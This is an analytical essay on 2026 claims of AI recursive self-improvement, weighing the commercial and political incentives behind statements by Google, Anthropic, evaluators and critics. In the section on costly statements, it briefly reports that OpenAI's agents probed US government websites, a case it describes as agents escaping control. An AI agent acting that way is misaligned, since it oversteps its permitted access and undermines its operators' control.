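Suppose investors who believe in RSI give a company enough money to double its experiment compute. If labour and compute contribute equally to research output, output rises by about 41%, even if AI does none of the research. Observers then see faster progress and conclude that RSI has begun, which attracts more money. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speedup, but extra experiment compute could still account for some of it.

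Money can't make good ideas easier to find. If each round of AI improving its own software yields less than the last, the extra spending buys one period of faster progress, and investors who expected more will be disappointed.

### What Google told different audiences

Brin made his October 2026 remark about the "RSI treadmill" in a company video about the new Gemini 4 Argon model. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports it alongside Pichai's more cautious statement to Kantrowitz that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI". Days later, Pichai told investors that he expected further acceleration "because of RSI", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*.

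These statements are compatible if Pichai's interview answer was about AI that works alone and his remark on the call was about AI that helps researchers. But he gave the calmer version in answer to a question about safety and the more exciting one to current and potential shareholders. The shares still fell sharply after the call, apparently because of weak growth in search revenue.

Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon is harder to reconcile with what investors heard. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes its findings:

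- DeepMind found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, partly on the basis of a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists.
- AI wrote over 75% of the production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits.
- The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.
- On an internal index of 92 tests, Gemini models had improved about 30% faster since April, but the difference was not statistically significant.

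Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. However, Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that in late November DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement for the recent leap in Gemini's abilities. Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by then, and AI may have contributed more to those. But Kavukcuoglu was also promoting a company that had just caught up with its rivals, and the October figures are better evidence than his remark.

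Google also had reasons to play down acceleration in the safety report. DeepMind's safety framework ties stronger safeguards to AI that substantially speeds up AI research, so finding such a speedup could mean paying for those safeguards.

### Are insiders more doubtful?

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough", in which uncertainty is lowest at a middle distance from the technical work. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them, so they had doubts. Officials who used the figures and were committed to the missiles had few. People who were alienated from the missile programme or committed to a rival technology, such as bombers, had more doubts than these officials.

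The simplest way to apply this to AI is to treat the researchers who build the models as the engineers:

| Group | What the trough predicts | What people said in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers building the models | Doubt | Most of those whom Gladstone AI, a security consultancy, interviewed expected RSI within 3–12 months |
| Executives and committed users | Confidence | Altman: "in the singularity"; Pichai: far from the end state |
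| Critics, and people committed to other approaches | Doubt | Salvaggio doubts that RSI is near; the AI Futures Project expects full automation of AI research in 2027 |

MacKenzie's account fits these cases poorly. Altman's remark, reported in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), shows the certainty MacKenzie would expect from someone who relies on other people's research. But the researchers Gladstone AI interviewed were confident too, and Brin, who works on Gemini himself, sounded more excited than Pichai, who runs the whole company. Some of the people most convinced that RSI is coming work outside the companies and distrust them.

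The trough fits better if the "insiders" are the people who measure the acceleration. METR's team and the Anthropic researchers who went through the company's records were very unsure how to combine the evidence. Readers who saw only the conclusion were sometimes much surer. According to Salvaggio, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote after the report that AI as good as the best human researchers was "a couple of months away". An engineer who trains models all day may also know little about how much her company has sped up or why.

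Someone can also be very certain that a claim is false. A forecaster who expects full automation between 2027 and 2060 is less certain than one who is sure it won't happen before 2050, although the first may sound more like a believer. To test MacKenzie's idea properly, researchers would have to ask each group for a range of dates and compare the widths of the ranges. They would also have to include people who had left the companies, since employees who doubt the claim may be more likely to quit.

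### Anthropic's share offering

On 18 November 2026, 13 days after METR's report, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history. A private placement of $26 billion brought the total to over $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

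News reports gave the company valuations from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion for the same day. Some counted only existing shares, while others included options and unvested shares promised to staff.

| Share price | Existing shares only | Including options and unvested shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83, offer price | about $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $115, highest price that day | $1.5 trillion | just over $2 trillion |
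| $97.17, closing price | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

The $1.1 trillion figure is the closing value scaled down to the offer price. The other figures are from press reports, including The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

Anthropic's leaders had a lot to gain from a belief in fast progress. The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, but kept almost all their holdings. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stake at nearly $150 billion, so a 10% change in the share price changes its value by about $15 billion. The underwriting banks earned $550 million in fees.

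Anthropic also needs investors to stay optimistic. It has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), a bdnews24 news report. The money it raised would pay for about 12% of that. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would take more than 27 years of revenue to cover the commitments. Revenue is growing very quickly, but the commitments make sense only if that growth continues.

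Several investors in Anthropic's private placement, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, sell chips or computing to AI companies, so they gain from Anthropic's success both as shareholders and as suppliers. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* describes Pichai as a major investor in Anthropic, so his caution about RSI can't be just an attempt to disparage a rival.

Salvaggio connects METR's finding with the offering and says METR has "close ties" to the industry. Anthropic clearly had a motive to welcome the report, but it is much less clear that the claim raised the price. In early October, would-be buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and discussed $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November, the day METR published. During this decline, Anthropic said it might soon reach its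 threshold for dramatic acceleration. The valuation might have fallen further without that statement, but there is no obvious benefit in the figures.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists can test this better by comparing its share price with those of other AI companies in the hours after each new statement about recursive self-improvement.

### How a warning can advertise

Investors may read "our AI is becoming dangerously powerful" as "our AI is becoming powerful". Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that Anthropic will be worth $5 trillion, an 85% chance that it will be worth $1 trillion, and a 5% chance that the government will shut it down, making it worthless. She values it at $1.35 trillion. Then a warning persuades her that AI is progressing faster than she thought, and she raises the chance of the $5 trillion outcome to 20% and the chance of a shutdown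 to 15%. She now values the company at $1.65 trillion, although she thinks a shutdown is three times as likely.

Other people in the industry think Anthropic's warnings are bad for business. The investor Gavin Baker blamed chief executive Dario Amodei for feeding a backlash against data centres, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (The Indian Express). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, suspected him of wanting rules that suit large companies. Amodei replied that he talked about benefits as much as risks, and that the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused him of an "alarmist approach" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). A warning can attract investors and also alarm voters, so both groups of critics could be partly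 right.

Even a proven commercial motive would not show that the claim is false. Anthropic's interest is a reason to give little weight to its unsupported statements, but that interest doesn't change how its models score. Salvaggio's best argument doesn't depend on motives either. It is that models trained to produce checkable answers won't necessarily develop the other abilities self-improvement requires.

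### Statements that cost something

On 12 September 2026, as the offering approached, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic CEO Calls to Slow Frontier Model Development Amid 'AI Doomsday' Concerns*, he wrote that RSI had started to happen across the industry and should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

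In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow, and argues that the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself. A limit on the rate of progress would favour the leader. Suppose one company is 10 points ahead on an index and both companies gain 14 points a year. The follower needs about nine months to reach the leader's current level. If both slow to seven points a year, the lead is still 10 points, but the follower needs 17 months. A limit on how capable models may become would instead favour the follower, which could catch up while the leader waited.

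Still, the call was risky for Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes speculation that the banks might lower the valuation or postpone the offering. By contrast, Altman gave up little when he said safety concerns would keep OpenAI from listing in 2026, since the company had probably not planned to list before 2027.

Employees have made more direct sacrifices. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, left before his equity vested. Signing an employees' letter such as *Pacing the Frontier* is a smaller sacrifice, though it may still harm a career. The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. Because a pause is expensive, it is good evidence that OpenAI took the danger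 seriously. But the danger was agents escaping control, so the pause is weak evidence about how fast AI improves AI.

A statement that harms the speaker's own interests is evidence that the speaker is sincere, but weaker evidence that the statement is true. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong about AI making them faster, though they had no reason to lie about it.

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are less contrary to its interests than they seem. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the documents for an offering, even if the company didn't mean to mislead anyone. A company therefore has good reason to list a risk it considers unlikely. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, said that approved disclosures limit Anthropic's liability for fraud if a disaster occurs. The warning that AI could advance faster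 than oversight is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. The company's statement about the threshold for dramatic acceleration is somewhat stronger evidence, because it concerns Anthropic's own research and investors could also sue over exaggeration.

### Evaluators, safety groups and sceptics

METR needs access from the companies, so it has a reason not to embarrass them. But an evaluator that finds nothing worrying may struggle to justify its funding, and organisations like METR would have far more work and influence if governments adopted Amodei's first step. These pressures don't all favour a finding of acceleration, and METR would lose much of its value if later data showed that it had exaggerated.

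Safety groups have a more obvious interest in the danger seeming near. Donors are more likely to fund work on a danger that might arrive next year than on one expected in 2060, and researchers who think AI is about to become dangerous are more likely to join such groups. But a group that names a date takes a risk, because everyone can see if the prediction fails.

The best-known sceptics have interests too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September 2026 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. A uniform limit on progress would have kept Meta behind the leading companies. But he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, which is evidence that he took some of the risks seriously.

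Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Nvidia benefits when customers expect AI to become much more capable, and suffers if fear of AI leads governments to restrict the building of data centres, so Huang had a reason to praise AI's potential and dismiss its dangers. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy. His company, AMI Labs, is developing a different approach, so like the bomber advocates in MacKenzie's history, he is criticising a technology that competes with his own.

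Timing can help to distinguish conviction from self-interest. LeCun criticised large language models while his employer was spending billions on them, and Yudkowsky argued for RSI years before any company could use it to sell shares. Commercial interest can't explain why either man first held his view, though it may explain why the view has spread.

### How the claim enters policy

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, fears that alarm about uncontrollable RSI will lead to laws against using AI to improve AI. He compares this to the climate movement, parts of which he thinks moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing economic growth. He agrees that handing control of AI development to AI would be a bad idea and supports laws to prevent it, but he argues that a broader ban would stop useful work. Companies already use AI to monitor agents for bad behaviour, improve security and study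 how models work, and safety research might be impossible without it.

Such a ban would badly hurt Ball's employer, OpenAI, though he writes in a personal capacity. His fear has some basis, since Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, announced a bill in September to ban self-improving AI, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*. The bill's effect would depend heavily on how it defined "self-improving". If the term covered any AI that helps to build AI, the law would forbid an engineer from using Claude to fix a bug in training code, but if it covered only systems that build their successors without people, no company would have to change anything yet.

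However, a ban on fully autonomous development would not address speed. Ball accepts that faster progress under human direction could significantly raise the risks in areas such as chemical design. If safety tests take three months and development moves at twice its usual pace, models make six months of ordinary progress during the tests, even if people approve every experiment.

Regulators would also need to know how much of the research people really direct. That need is one of the best arguments for placing outside evaluators inside the companies permanently. Ball, Amodei and Altman all support such placements. METR spent 11 weeks studying data from a company whose models were changing every month. A permanent team could follow the same measures over time, see who makes which decisions, and warn of a speedup before the company publishes anything. Pichai also supports independent evaluators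 and compares them to financial auditors. Companies pay their own auditors, however. Evaluators would need separate funding and a right to publish important findings, or the public might learn little more than it did from METR's redacted report.

The US and Chinese governments reacted to Amodei's call mainly as rivals. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Neither response is evidence against RSI, because a leader who believed in a runaway loop might be even less willing to pause. The first country to start one could gain a lead its rivals would never close.

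American policy could change after the midterm elections of November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* mentions investors' worries about growing public hostility to AI and a crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress. Much of that hostility is directed at data centres, and voters who oppose them may be concerned about electricity bills or noise and have no view on whether AI is speeding up its own development.
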